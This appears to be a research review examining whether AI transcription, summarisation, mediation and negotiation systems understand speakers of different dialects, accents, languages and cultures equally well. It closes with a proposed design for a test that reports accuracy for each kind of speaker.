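The word game is closer to stake inference than an exam is, where the question makes clear what is wanted. The speaker isn't allowed to say the answer, so the listener has to work it out from hints spread over several turns. The word is assigned beforehand, so the ground truth doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the conversation. An in-group listener, a partner from the same country, found every word in the test. When a model fails, the conversation therefore probably did contain enough information, although the partner also heard the speaker's tone of voice.

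But a describer wants to be understood and has no reason to be tactful. The answer is a single word, whereas in a meeting several people each have several stakes of differing strength.

The table gives the percentage of words each model got right, before and after fine-tuning on conversations in the same variety. Srirag and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-4.

| Model and task | US | Indian | Gap | US, fine-tuned | Indian, fine-tuned | Gap |
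|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prediction | 67.8 | 45.6 | 22.2 | – | – | – |
| GPT-3.5, prediction | 52.7 | 34.4 | 18.3 | 59.1 | 40.0 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, prediction | 60.5 | 43.8 | 16.7 | 65.3 | 54.4 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4, selection | 78.8 | 72.5 | 6.3 | – | – | – |
| GPT-3.5, selection | 50.8 | 47.5 | 3.3 | 71.3 | 60.6 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, selection | 67.5 | 56.9 | 10.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 0.2 |

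These results describe older models, since all three date from early 2024 or before. All three did worse on the Indian conversations than on the US ones. With 311 US and 160 Indian conversations in the test, GPT-4's gap is nearly five standard errors in prediction but only 1.5 in selection, so the selection gap could be chance.

Fine-tuning on just 103 US and 52 Indian conversations raised accuracy for both groups in every case, but it did not always make the models fairer. On the selection task, it closed the gap between the groups for Llama and widened it for GPT-3.5.

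### Dialect, or a different game?

The Indian conversations were longer, averaging 6.8 turns and 57 words, compared with 4.1 turns and 42 words for the US ones. Srirag and colleagues attribute this to the American players' greater familiarity with the target words, many of which came from Western culture. One Indian describer got the guesser to say "idli", a breakfast food, then used its sound to hint at "Adele". Others broke a name into pieces and described each piece. In samples of 30 conversations that the models got wrong, this tactic contributed to 16 of GPT-4's errors on Indian conversations and only 3 on US ones. The tactic isn't a feature of Indian English, since an American who had never heard of Adele might have done the same.

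The Indian players, recruited in Hyderabad, were also native speakers of Telugu, so their results could reflect Indian English, the influence of Telugu, or both.

Srirag and colleagues made two altered sets of conversations that help separate the effects of dialect from those of playing style. A rule-based program added Indian English grammar to the US conversations, and GPT-4 removed dialect features from the Indian ones. The table compares the effects on prediction, in percentage points.

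| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gap between US and Indian conversations | 22.2 | 18.3 | 16.7 |
| Loss from adding Indian grammar to US conversations | 7.8 | 12.7 | 6.5 |
| Gain from removing dialect from Indian conversations | 0.2 | 5.3 | 2.0 |

Removing dialect closed only about 1% of GPT-4's gap, 12% of Llama's and 29% of GPT-3.5's. It should have closed most of the gap if dialect caused most of it. Srirag and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that models understand Indian English poorly, but for prediction, that explanation fits only GPT-3.5 even moderately well. Most of GPT-4's gap probably came from differences in how the groups played.

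The losses in the middle row suggest that dialect grammar also did some harm, but both comparisons are imperfect. GPT-4 sometimes wrote a summary instead of a cleaned-up conversation, which may have deleted clues, and both altered sets leave out conversations that the software failed to convert.

The other half of MD3 would allow a fairer comparison. In its picture game, the describer talks about one photograph until the guesser can pick it out of twelve similar ones, such as twelve dogs of the same breed. Knowing Western celebrities doesn't help, and Indian pairs won 90.6% of these games while US pairs won 91.3%. A model that can read images could take the guesser's place.

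Newer work has not settled the matter, and no one seems to have rerun the word game on the leading models of 2026. In a 2025 follow-up cited in *Far Out* (2026), a study of slang in Australian and Indian English, two of the original researchers and Eisenstein try a dialect adapter, a small trainable addition to a model, on the same game. Other recent tests, such as *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026), compare matched wordings rather than recorded conversations.

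### From voice to transcript

Professional transcribers, nearly always from the speakers' own country, typed up the MD3 conversations. An assistant in a spoken meeting usually depends on speech recognition software instead. The standard measure of its mistakes is the *word error rate*:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words the software replaced, left out and added, and $N$ is the number of words the person said. When Eisenstein and colleagues ran a small version of OpenAI's Whisper on MD3, the error rate was 22% for the US recordings, 33% for the Indian and 39% for the Nigerian. The US recordings had less background noise, so accent accounts for only part of the difference.

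The best-known measurement, now dated, is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020). It tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, matching the excerpts by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong is useless, 23% of the excerpts from Black speakers produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of those from white speakers. Error rates were higher for people who used more features of African American English. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used few of these features, and their error rate was close to that of white Californians.

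Koenecke and colleagues found that the gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. They concluded that the systems had trouble with pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar.

In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) tested five speech recognition models on 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the error rate for the whole utterance, while shortening the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test", mostly affected that word alone. Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

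Mojarad and Tang also cite earlier work in which speech recognisers made more errors on habitual "be" than on other uses of the word, and could transcribe "be comin'" as "became". Even if a language model can correctly interpret Marcus's "I be working Saturdays", the transcript it receives may be missing the "be".

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent measurement for second-language accents. The researchers tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, seven of which included second-language speakers. In each set, they compared error rates for a standard accent, usually mainstream American, and the accent with the highest average error rate. Averaged over all the systems, the gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points across the sets. It shrank reliably over the years in only two of the eight sets, and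 in one of those it was wider again in the newest systems.

Because Metzger and colleagues picked the worst accent in each set, a typical second-language speaker will face a smaller gap. The changes they found between systems are more worrying for buyers of this software. On one set of simple sentences, the error rate for speakers whose first language was Nkore, spoken in Uganda, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with an earlier Whisper model. Error rates for American speakers rose much less when a newer system did worse. An organisation that switched tools could therefore see no change for most of its staff, even if the new tool wrongly transcribed much of what a few people said.

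Speech recognisers' error rates for second-language English speakers seem to depend partly on the speakers' first language. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, found that error rates generally rose with the distance between a speaker's first language and English. A recogniser would therefore probably make more mistakes with Kenji's English than with Élise's. But distance explained between 1% and 56% of the variation in error rates, depending on the recordings and the model, and one dataset showed the opposite pattern. The speakers in that dataset all lived in the United States, and four listeners who tried to tell the first-language and second-language speakers apart were right only 59% of the time.

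### One lost word

An error rate doesn't show whether the mistakes matter. Suppose Ruth says, "I can't do Sunday." If the software writes "I can't do a Sunday", it has made one error in four words, but her meaning is still clear. If it writes "I can do Sunday", the error rate is the same 25%, but Ruth now appears to be available. In the scheduling example, her score for Sunday would fall from 10 to 0. Even if the assistant understood everyone else perfectly, Sunday's total would fall from 20 to 10, below Friday's 12, and the group would choose Sunday, the worst day.

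Opportunities for this kind of mistake are common. In *InterView-C* (2026), a collection of recorded survey interviews, about a fifth of the sentences contain a negation.

Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, give examples of errors by a version of Whisper. They used existing recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, who spoke into good microphones in a quiet room. The software transcribed "I did look at that" as "I didn't look at that", and "I were like- just messing about", which uses a northern English past tense, as "I don't like just messing about". An assistant reading the second transcript would record a dislike the speaker never expressed.

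Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts, and most were replaced words. Of these replacements, 88.5% changed the meaning. About half made no sense in context, so a reader or a language model has a reason to doubt them. But 26.5% made sense and sounded like the original while meaning something else, or about three per minute of speech, calculated from the published totals. Many of these would not affect a decision, and Harrington and colleagues don't count how many involved a negation. The study had no speakers with a standard accent, so it illustrates the errors but doesn't measure an accuracy gap.

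Asking people to check the transcript may not be enough. In a pilot study by Harrington and colleagues, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected wrong pronouns and place names. Pronouns matter here because the software changed "both of us" to "both of you", which changes whose preference it is.

A better score would weigh errors by their consequences. In one case from *WER is Unaware* (2025), a patient's "been feeling fine" was transcribed as "it's sitting fine", which raised the error rate but did not change what a doctor would understand. In *SITAR*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a score that separates errors of wording from errors that change how a listener takes a remark, and treats errors that change the outcome as the most serious. Turning "depart at fifteen" into "depart at fifty" changes a single word but could make someone miss a train. Calculating a score like this separately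 for each accent would show the consequences of errors better than the word error rate does.

### The right words from the wrong person

Software can also transcribe a remark perfectly but attribute it to the wrong speaker. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) points out that this can assign a decision or task to the wrong person.

The mistake can also change what the group decides. Suppose the software attributes Kenji's refusal of Sunday to Ruth, who has already refused. The record then contains one objection instead of two, Sunday's total is again 10, and the group again picks Sunday.

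*MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models keep track of speakers. Three computer-generated voices discuss a question, then one of them asks the model something about the conversation, such as who disagreed with Jack. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

| Model | What it received | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Transcript without speaker labels | 4.8 |
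| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Transcript with correct speaker labels | 87.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Audio | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Audio | 34.4 |
| Covo-Audio, the best of ten real-time systems | Audio | 32.6 |

The first two rows differ so much partly because Shih and colleagues kept only questions that a model could answer with speaker names but not without them. The audio results are more informative. Gemini lost 14 points when it had to tell the voices apart itself, and the systems built for live conversation did far worse. Real meetings should be harder still, since the test used distinctive voices, no background noise and no overlapping speech. Newer models may do better.

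Shih and colleagues report results by task and model, not by accent. *MSU-Bench*, which uses telephone calls, meetings and film clips, asks models to identify a speaker's accent but doesn't report whether they attribute remarks less accurately to people with particular accents. Software trained on little speech in an accent might be worse at telling apart two colleagues who share it, but neither test can confirm this.

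An older study, *Exploring racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics*, tested a 2021 Microsoft service that matches a voice to a known speaker. It identified 78% of white speakers correctly, 70% of Latino speakers, 66% of Black speakers and 61% of Asian speakers. The service could handle only 24 people at a time, and the recordings were apparently not ordinary speech, so the figures may not apply to meetings.

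*Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) describes two error rates, one that counts wrong speaker labels as errors and one that ignores them. The difference between the two estimates how many errors in a real conversation come from crediting words to the wrong person. Anyone with labelled recordings could calculate this difference for each accent, and *PAREDA* (2026), a collection of research discussions between people with different accents, might be a good place to start.

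## Systems that summarise debates and mediate disputes

Even with a perfect transcript, an assistant could write minutes or propose compromises that serve some speakers less well than others. Parliamentary debates are useful for checking minutes because their transcripts record who spoke, when, in which language and for which party.

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five language models write English summaries of 50 European Parliament debates (1,242 speeches) from 2005 and 2006. They chose those years, before the Parliament stopped translating its transcripts, so that they could compare summaries of the original speeches with summaries of an official English translation. Their scores measure how well a summary conveys each speaker's position, which is related to stake inference but leaves out how much the matter means to the speaker.

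### Checking a summary speaker by speaker

Evaluators usually score a summary by comparing the whole summary with the whole debate, which can miss errors about who said what. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with three people discussing an office budget. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul thinks that would waste money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries.

| Summary of the discussion | Score for the whole summary | Average score per speaker |
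|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's views swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

A summary that swaps John's and Paul's views scores higher than an accurate paraphrase on the usual measure, but the paraphrase scores slightly higher on the measure in the right-hand column.

To calculate it, a separate model (Qwen3 30B) reads only the summary and lists the issues, positions, arguments and proposals that the summary attributes to one speaker. Software then compares this reconstruction with the speaker's original speech using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. If the summary omits the speaker, the score is 0. Three people checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate.

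### Speaking order

In the simplest version of the experiment, a model read the whole debate and summarised it in one step. In the most elaborate version, it first summarised each speech under fixed headings, then combined all the positions into one summary, all the arguments into another and so on, and finally merged these into a report. The table gives scores calculated from the published regression coefficients for the first speaker in a debate, one in the middle and the last.

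| Model | In one go: first | Middle | Last | In stages: first | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

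When summarising a debate in a single pass, the two Claude models conveyed the opening speaker's position far better than the positions of speakers in the middle. GPT-5 covered speakers much more evenly. The two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, did poorly throughout and left out many of the middle speakers.

Working in stages raised the middle speaker's score for all five models. But it also lowered the first speaker's score for GPT-5 and both Claude models, so some of the gain in equality came from representing early speakers less well.

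Cunningham and colleagues also tried a shorter procedure, in which the model summarised each speech and merged the summaries straight away. They conclude that working in stages consistently reduces the bias, but their figures fully support this only for the longer procedure. With the shorter one, Phi-4's score for the last speaker rose from 0.19 to 0.55, while its score for the middle speaker stayed at 0.08.

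Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers did not reduce the bias in any of them. It also made GPT-5 less accurate overall, lowering its score for a middle speaker from 0.42 to 0.28.

An effect of speaking order could easily be mistaken for an effect of language. If second-language speakers tend to speak later than others, a summary that favours early speakers will underrepresent them even if the model understood every word. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimated the two effects separately.

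### Language

Languages were grouped by their number of Wikipedia articles, a rough guide to how much text in each language a model saw in training. Speakers of less common languages generally got lower scores. With the Claude models, speaking a language other than English clearly lowered a speaker's score, and working in stages helped only in one case (Haiku 4.5 with medium-sized languages). The small models represented speakers in the middle of a debate so poorly that any difference between languages was undetectable. Speaking order had a stronger effect than language throughout.

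The penalty remained when the models worked from the official English translations, although Cunningham and colleagues had expected it to disappear. They suggest that the translations had already lost some information, because the Parliament often translated a speech into a third language before English.

The scoring method is another possible cause. The software compared each English reconstruction with the speech in its original language, so a Finnish speech might score lower than an English one even if the summary were perfect. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that such software is less reliable for less common languages. Scoring careful human summaries the same way would show how much of the difference in scores comes from the method. Until then, the result is only weak evidence that the models understood some speakers less well.

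The study also doesn't cover dialects or second-language English. A Dutch member who chose to speak English would count as an English speaker.

### Left out or misrepresented

A speaker can score badly because the summary omits their position or distorts it. To tell these apart, Cunningham and colleagues split the score into *recall* and *precision*. Recall is how much of the speech reappears in the summary, so omissions lower it. Precision is how much of what the summary attributes to the speaker is supported by the speech, so distortions lower it.

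They used this split to examine political parties. Left-of-centre speakers got higher scores than others, especially with the Claude models. The difference was mainly in recall, meaning that the summaries included more of what these speakers said, and there was little sign that they distorted other parties' positions more. There is no similar breakdown for languages, so it is unclear whether the models left out more of a Finnish speaker's points or got more of them wrong.

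The scores also penalise omission more than reversal. In the doughnut example, Ringo gets 0 when the summary leaves him out. When the summary swaps John's and Paul's views, the average score is 0.50, so each of them still gets about 0.37 if Ringo's score stays at 0.77. A reversal may do more harm to a group making a decision because it is harder to catch, as with Élise's doubt about Saturday.

Omission also affects people with unusual opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected opinions on ten public questions from 3,000 people in the United States and used language models to summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers used these ratings to train a scoring model and applied it to 18 language models, which tended to underrepresent less common opinions. The scoring model's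 ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.48, so it is better suited to comparing models than to checking whether a summary represents a particular person. If the speakers of a dialect share an unusual opinion, summaries would tend to underrepresent them however well the model understood their words.

Direct evidence on dialect is older. *Dialect Diversity in Text Summarization on Twitter* (2020) tested programs that summarise a topic by selecting existing tweets. For many search terms, every program produced a summary with less dialect diversity than the original collection. One exception was the word "morning", for which tweets in African American English made up at least 40% of two programs' summaries but only 20% of the original tweets.

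Current models rewrite what people said instead of selecting excerpts, so a summary can include a speaker's point without keeping their dialect. Counting tweets in each dialect would not detect that the point was included. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, propose a more suitable measure, which compares how fully a summary covers the content of documents from different social groups.

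### A mediator that already knows the preferences

A mediator has to act on what people want as well as describe it. Hale and Gratch tested this with the KODIS dispute over a basketball jersey. In 164 disputes, a person played the seller and GPT-4o played the buyer. An AI mediator joined some disputes, a human novice joined others, and the rest had no mediator. After every message, GPT-5 mini rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10, and a rating above 7 prompted GPT-5 to write an intervention.

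| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human novice | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be chance (p = 0.53). There is slightly better evidence that the AI mediator helped people reach more valuable agreements. When the two sides' priorities left plenty of room for a trade, pairs with the AI mediator earned more points in total than pairs with a human one, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). The AI mediator suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Sellers' messages also became less negative after the AI mediator intervened.

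The AI mediator could see how both sides had divided their 100 points among the issues, so these results don't show that it could infer what people wanted. The human mediators could see the points too, but they rarely suggested a trade. Knowing people's priorities and using that knowledge well are evidently different skills, as Brett and Okumura also found with American and Japanese negotiators.

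The stated preferences weren't stable either, given the average correlation of only 0.58 between sellers' rankings before and after the task. For a ranking of four issues, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{4\,(4^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is how many places an issue has moved. Somebody who swapped their first priority with their second, and their third with their fourth, would get 0.6. An average of 0.58 therefore amounts to a good deal of reshuffling, and by the end a mediator relying on the first ranking could be pressing for something the seller no longer cared about most.

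The experiment also can't show whether the mediator would work as well outside the United States. Hale and Gratch recommend extra care in disputes between people from different cultures, warning that language models may take an overly Western perspective.

### Mediators that have to work out the preferences

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) tested a system built on GPT-4o that had to infer what people wanted. Thirty-eight students prepared for a simulated dispute between flatmates about chores, guests and quiet hours. Each had a private conversation of 8 to 10 minutes with either the system or a professional mediator. The system's estimates of the students' preferences had a typical error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the human mediators, and became more accurate as the conversation went on.

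This is encouraging, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and it was compared with professionals. But the system estimates 11 things about each person, including their emotional state, so the figures may not describe priorities alone. A private conversation is also easier than a meeting, because the mediator can ask about a vague answer and the student has no flatmate present to offend. That might especially help indirect speakers, but Bergen and Kraus did not compare students by language or style.

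Their study also suggests that a mediator can change what people want. Students rated how important each issue was to them, from 1 to 5, before and after the conversation. The average rating rose by 0.20 after talking to the AI system and fell by 0.36 after talking to a human mediator. Bergen and Kraus connect this to the system affirming what students said in 36.6% of its messages, about twice the human rate. With so few students, the difference in ratings might be chance, but the mediator's influence is one possible reason why rankings recorded before and after a mediated dispute differ.

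Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, tested more recent mediators on harder disputes, using simulated people. They based 40 scenarios on real conflicts and had DeepSeek V3.2 play the parties. Each party had a private list of how much each topic mattered, adding up to 100. The mediators saw only the background, the topics and the conversation. The main score measures how much of the remaining disagreement a mediator removed:

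$$G = 100\left(1 - \frac{1 - A_1}{1 - A_0}\right)$$

Here $A_0$ is the level of agreement, from 0 to 1, that the parties reached without a mediator, and $A_1$ is the level they reached with one. If they reached 0.4 alone and 0.6 with help, the mediator would score 33. The eight models tested did not include the strongest models of 2026. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4 mini did best, averaging 34.4, and Qwen3 30B did worst, averaging 15.7.

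Yun and colleagues varied culture by giving each party a description based on average scores for the United States, South Korea or China. The American description emphasised direct expression, and the Korean one emphasised a preference for implicit consensus. All the parties wrote in English. The mediators were less effective when the parties' cultures were further from American norms. This effect was smaller than that of aggressive bargaining or strong emotions, but more consistent.

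The mediators may have misread the less direct parties, or they may have understood them and proposed unsuitable compromises. The simulation could also explain the result, because DeepSeek was imitating national averages and the parties may reflect its stereotype of a Korean negotiator more than any real one. Human raters confirmed that the simulated parties varied in emotion as instructed, but Yun and colleagues relied on earlier research for the cultural descriptions.

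The study scored agreement and the timing and effect of the mediator's messages, but did not test whether mediators misread the parties. It could have done so by asking each mediator to estimate the parties' private points, since the simulation already contains the right answers.

### Knowing when to step in

A mediator who misses an objection may also fail to intervene when needed. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CC-MEDIATION*, had GPT-4o mini write 1,661 conversations in English between people from different countries whose values clash, for example over what makes a good neighbour. Six models read 158 of these conversations and named the turn at which a mediator should intervene. The right answer was always between the third and eighth turns, so a random guess among those six turns would be right about 17% of the time.

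| Model | Right turn (%) | Right turn after step-by-step reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.8 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.3 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.7 | 30.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0 | 6.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.7 | 5.7 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 11.3 | 18.2 |

When they were wrong, all the models except Llama 3.1 8B mostly or always chose a turn that was too early. The turns these models chose also contained fewer phrases typical of a cultural conflict than the other turns. Lee and colleagues conclude that these models favoured early positions instead of responding to what people said.

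These models are from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The test is also somewhat artificial, because the right answer is the turn at which Lee and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to start the disagreement. After training on another 1,503 of the conversations, three of the small models found the right turn 92% to 98% of the time. This suggests that the disagreements GPT-4o mini writes start in a recognisable way, which those between real people may not.

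Lee and colleagues also measure whether a mediator's message makes people more accepting of the other person's culture, based on what those people write next. They point out that people may write accepting words only to save face or avoid conflict. If Kenji dropped his objection to Sunday out of politeness, a score like this could count the mediation as a success.

### Models that bargain in different languages

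People may also ask a model to negotiate on their behalf. Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, had two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash haggle in English and in Korean over 12 second-hand items and rental listings, with the same private target prices in both languages.

The copies reached a deal in 52.5% of the English negotiations and 77.3% of the Korean ones. Buyers opened with almost the same offers in both languages, but Korean-speaking sellers then conceded more. When the two sides agreed, the average price was halfway from the buyer's target to the seller's in English, but only about a quarter of the way in Korean. These averages come from different sets of successful negotiations, so the comparison is imperfect. With a second model, Qwen3.7 Flash, the difference in agreement rates was smaller and could be due to chance.

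As with the reworded consumer complaints that received different remedies, the outcome changed although the facts did not. But each copy had its own exact target, and Eom and Khandwekar did not test whether it correctly inferred the other side's. Korean-speaking sellers softened their refusals and counter-offers more often, so the models may simply have bargained more gently in Korean. The instructions were also in Korean, and "headstrong" may sound weaker in translation.

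*The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found less consistent effects in 4,320 games between older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one game, a player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both players get nothing if the other refuses. The second player accepted 93% of proposals in English, 87% in Punjabi and 84% in Gujarati. In another game, players swapped more resources in Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati than in English but ended up with about the same amounts. This study, too, measured what the players did and won, but not what either player inferred about the other's preferences.

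## How to design a test that reports accuracy for each kind of speaker

To measure what these studies leave out, an experiment could record conversations among several people and compare an AI's estimate of what each person has at stake with that person's own account. It would report the results separately for each kind of speaker.

In the design below, people meet in groups of four to plan a real event, such as a lunch that the researchers pay for. Each group decides the date, place and menu. Each person takes part in three such conversations, with different partners each time. An AI then reads each transcript and estimates which option each person prefers on each issue and how much that issue matters to them.

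### Recording what people want

Before and after each conversation, everyone privately divides 100 points among the three issues and marks their preferred option on each. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is practical. Its 879 participants, in groups of three, privately split a budget among three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes and then split it again. Groups that agreed more had more influence over the real donations, so the second split partly reflects a wish to agree. To avoid this, nobody in the lunch study should gain by matching anyone else's ratings.

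Researchers should score an estimate made at the end of a conversation against the second rating, given after the conversation, because people can change their minds as they talk. They can measure how much of the difference between the two ratings is noise by asking a random quarter of participants to rate the issues twice before the conversation, with an unrelated task in between.

Noise in the recorded ratings limits how accurately anyone can predict them. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how people judge images, uses the standard result from test theory that a measurement with reliability $r$ has a correlation of $\sqrt{r}$ with the true score. If noise alone kept the before-and-after correlation in Hale and Gratch's jersey dispute down to 0.58, even a perfect reader's estimates would correlate at only about 0.76 with the recorded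 ratings.

The limit that speakers' own consistency sets on accuracy can also differ between groups. Suppose direct speakers give the same priority order twice 90% of the time and indirect speakers 75% of the time. An AI that is right about 72% of the direct speakers and 60% of the indirect ones reaches 80% of each group's consistency rate, so the 12-point gap may not reflect any difference in how well it understands them. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports a similar adjustment for models that imitate particular survey respondents. The models predicted 71.7% of answers correctly, which is 87.7% of the rate at which people repeat their own answers. The test should report both raw and adjusted figures, since an adjustment based on a poor estimate of consistency could hide a real gap.

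In one of the three conversations, researchers could instead assign the points at random and pay for them in cash, as in the camping negotiations. Every kind of speaker would then have the same mix of priorities, so the AI couldn't do better for one group by guessing that group's usual priorities. But people may be less tactful about assigned points than about their own needs. A gap in accuracy between groups is more convincing if it appears with both real and assigned priorities.

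Outside annotators are a poor substitute for the speakers. Li, Zhou and colleagues asked 123 social media users to label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, then asked other people and five AI models to label the same posts (*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, 2025). Measured against the posters' own labels, annotators who shared the poster's age group, gender and race had an F1 score of 0.32, and those who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. The models, from 2024 or earlier, averaged 0.40. Choosing among 27 emotions and "neutral" is harder than ranking three issues, but the scores are low enough that an AI could agree with annotators and still be wrong about the speaker.

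### Scoring an estimate

Exact match treats a near miss like a complete failure, and its chance level falls from 1 in 6 with three issues to 1 in 24 with four. Pairwise accuracy is more forgiving. It takes every pair of issues and counts how often the AI puts the more important one first:

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of issues, and guessing scores 50%. Neither score uses the points themselves, so the test also needs a distance between the real weights $w_m$ and the estimated weights $\hat{w}_m$:

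$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_m |w_m - \hat{w}_m|$$

This is the number of points, out of 100, that the AI put on the wrong issues. Suppose Kenji gives 60 points to the date, 30 to the place and 10 to the menu.

| Estimate (date, place, menu) | Exact match | Pairwise accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 45, 20 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 25 |
| 90, 6, 4 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 30 |
| Equal weights, without reading anything | – | – | 27 |

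The second estimate ranks Kenji's priorities correctly, but its weights are further from the truth than equal weights would be. A group that relied on it would give Kenji the date he wanted and ignore his views on the place. An AI could also correctly infer that the date matters most to Kenji but wrongly infer that he wants Sunday. None of these scores would detect that error, so researchers should separately count how often the AI identifies the preferred option.

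Confidence needs its own score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the estimate is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

An AI that is 80% confident in a wrong order adds 0.64 to the sum, and one that is 50% confident adds 0.25. Researchers should also compare average confidence with accuracy in each group. If the AI is 80% confident about everyone but right about only 60% of indirect speakers, it will rarely check with the people it misunderstands.

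A test should check whether a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, because good average calibration doesn't show this. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, had a model read negotiations between AI agents and name one side's top priority among five issues. The model's average confidence was about 53%, close to its accuracy of about 54%. But its confidence averaged 53.7% when it was right and 52.0% when it was wrong, so the confidence scores were almost useless for deciding which estimates to check.

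### Describing speakers without guessing

Each person gets a separate score for each trait. Nationality can help with recruitment, but it shouldn't determine anyone's score.

To measure directness, raters from the speaker's own language community judge how plainly the speaker expresses wishes in a separate warm-up conversation. If they judged the test conversation instead, they would tend to call speakers indirect whenever they couldn't tell what the speakers wanted, and accuracy for indirect speakers would be low by definition. The raters should score politeness separately, since people can be polite without hinting.

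A short language test measures proficiency better than years of study do. To measure dialect use, researchers can ask participants which varieties they speak and with whom, and count dialect features in the warm-up. Both are necessary because people who speak a dialect at home may not use it with strangers. Researchers can use a questionnaire to learn about politeness customs, such as whether the person would normally accept a colleague's first offer of help.

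Collecting this information puts speakers' privacy at risk. A person's dialect can reveal their ethnicity, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive, and a low proficiency score could harm an employee if a manager saw it. Even a table of averages can expose someone who is the only second-language speaker in a small department. An organisation should run the test with paid volunteers rather than its own staff, store trait scores apart from the transcripts, and publish no results for very small groups.

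Setting a minimum group size has a drawback, because small groups may be the ones the AI serves worst. Lequeu and colleagues analysed only groups with at least 25 members, to keep their statistics reliable. Li, Zhou and colleagues tried to include Hispanic and non-binary people but found too few on their recruitment platform. A report should list the groups it couldn't measure, so that readers don't assume the AI serves them well.

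### Separating misreading from missing information

Natural conversations show how large the gap is, but indirect speakers may also want different things or talk less. Matched rewriting removes those differences, and two rewrites of the same remarks would also help to explain the gap:

- An in-group listener, who hasn't seen the speaker's private ratings, rewrites the remarks in plain standard language.
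- The speaker rewrites them to say plainly what they meant.

The in-group listener can add only what a well-informed reader could get from the transcript, while the speaker can also add information that the transcript doesn't contain. The table uses invented results to show how this might work.

| Exact match (%) | Direct speakers | Indirect speakers |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original transcript | 80 | 60 |
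| AI, rewritten by an in-group listener | 80 | 72 |
| AI, rewritten by the speaker | 80 | 80 |
| In-group listeners, original transcript | 83 | 74 |
| Out-group listeners, original transcript | 81 | 61 |

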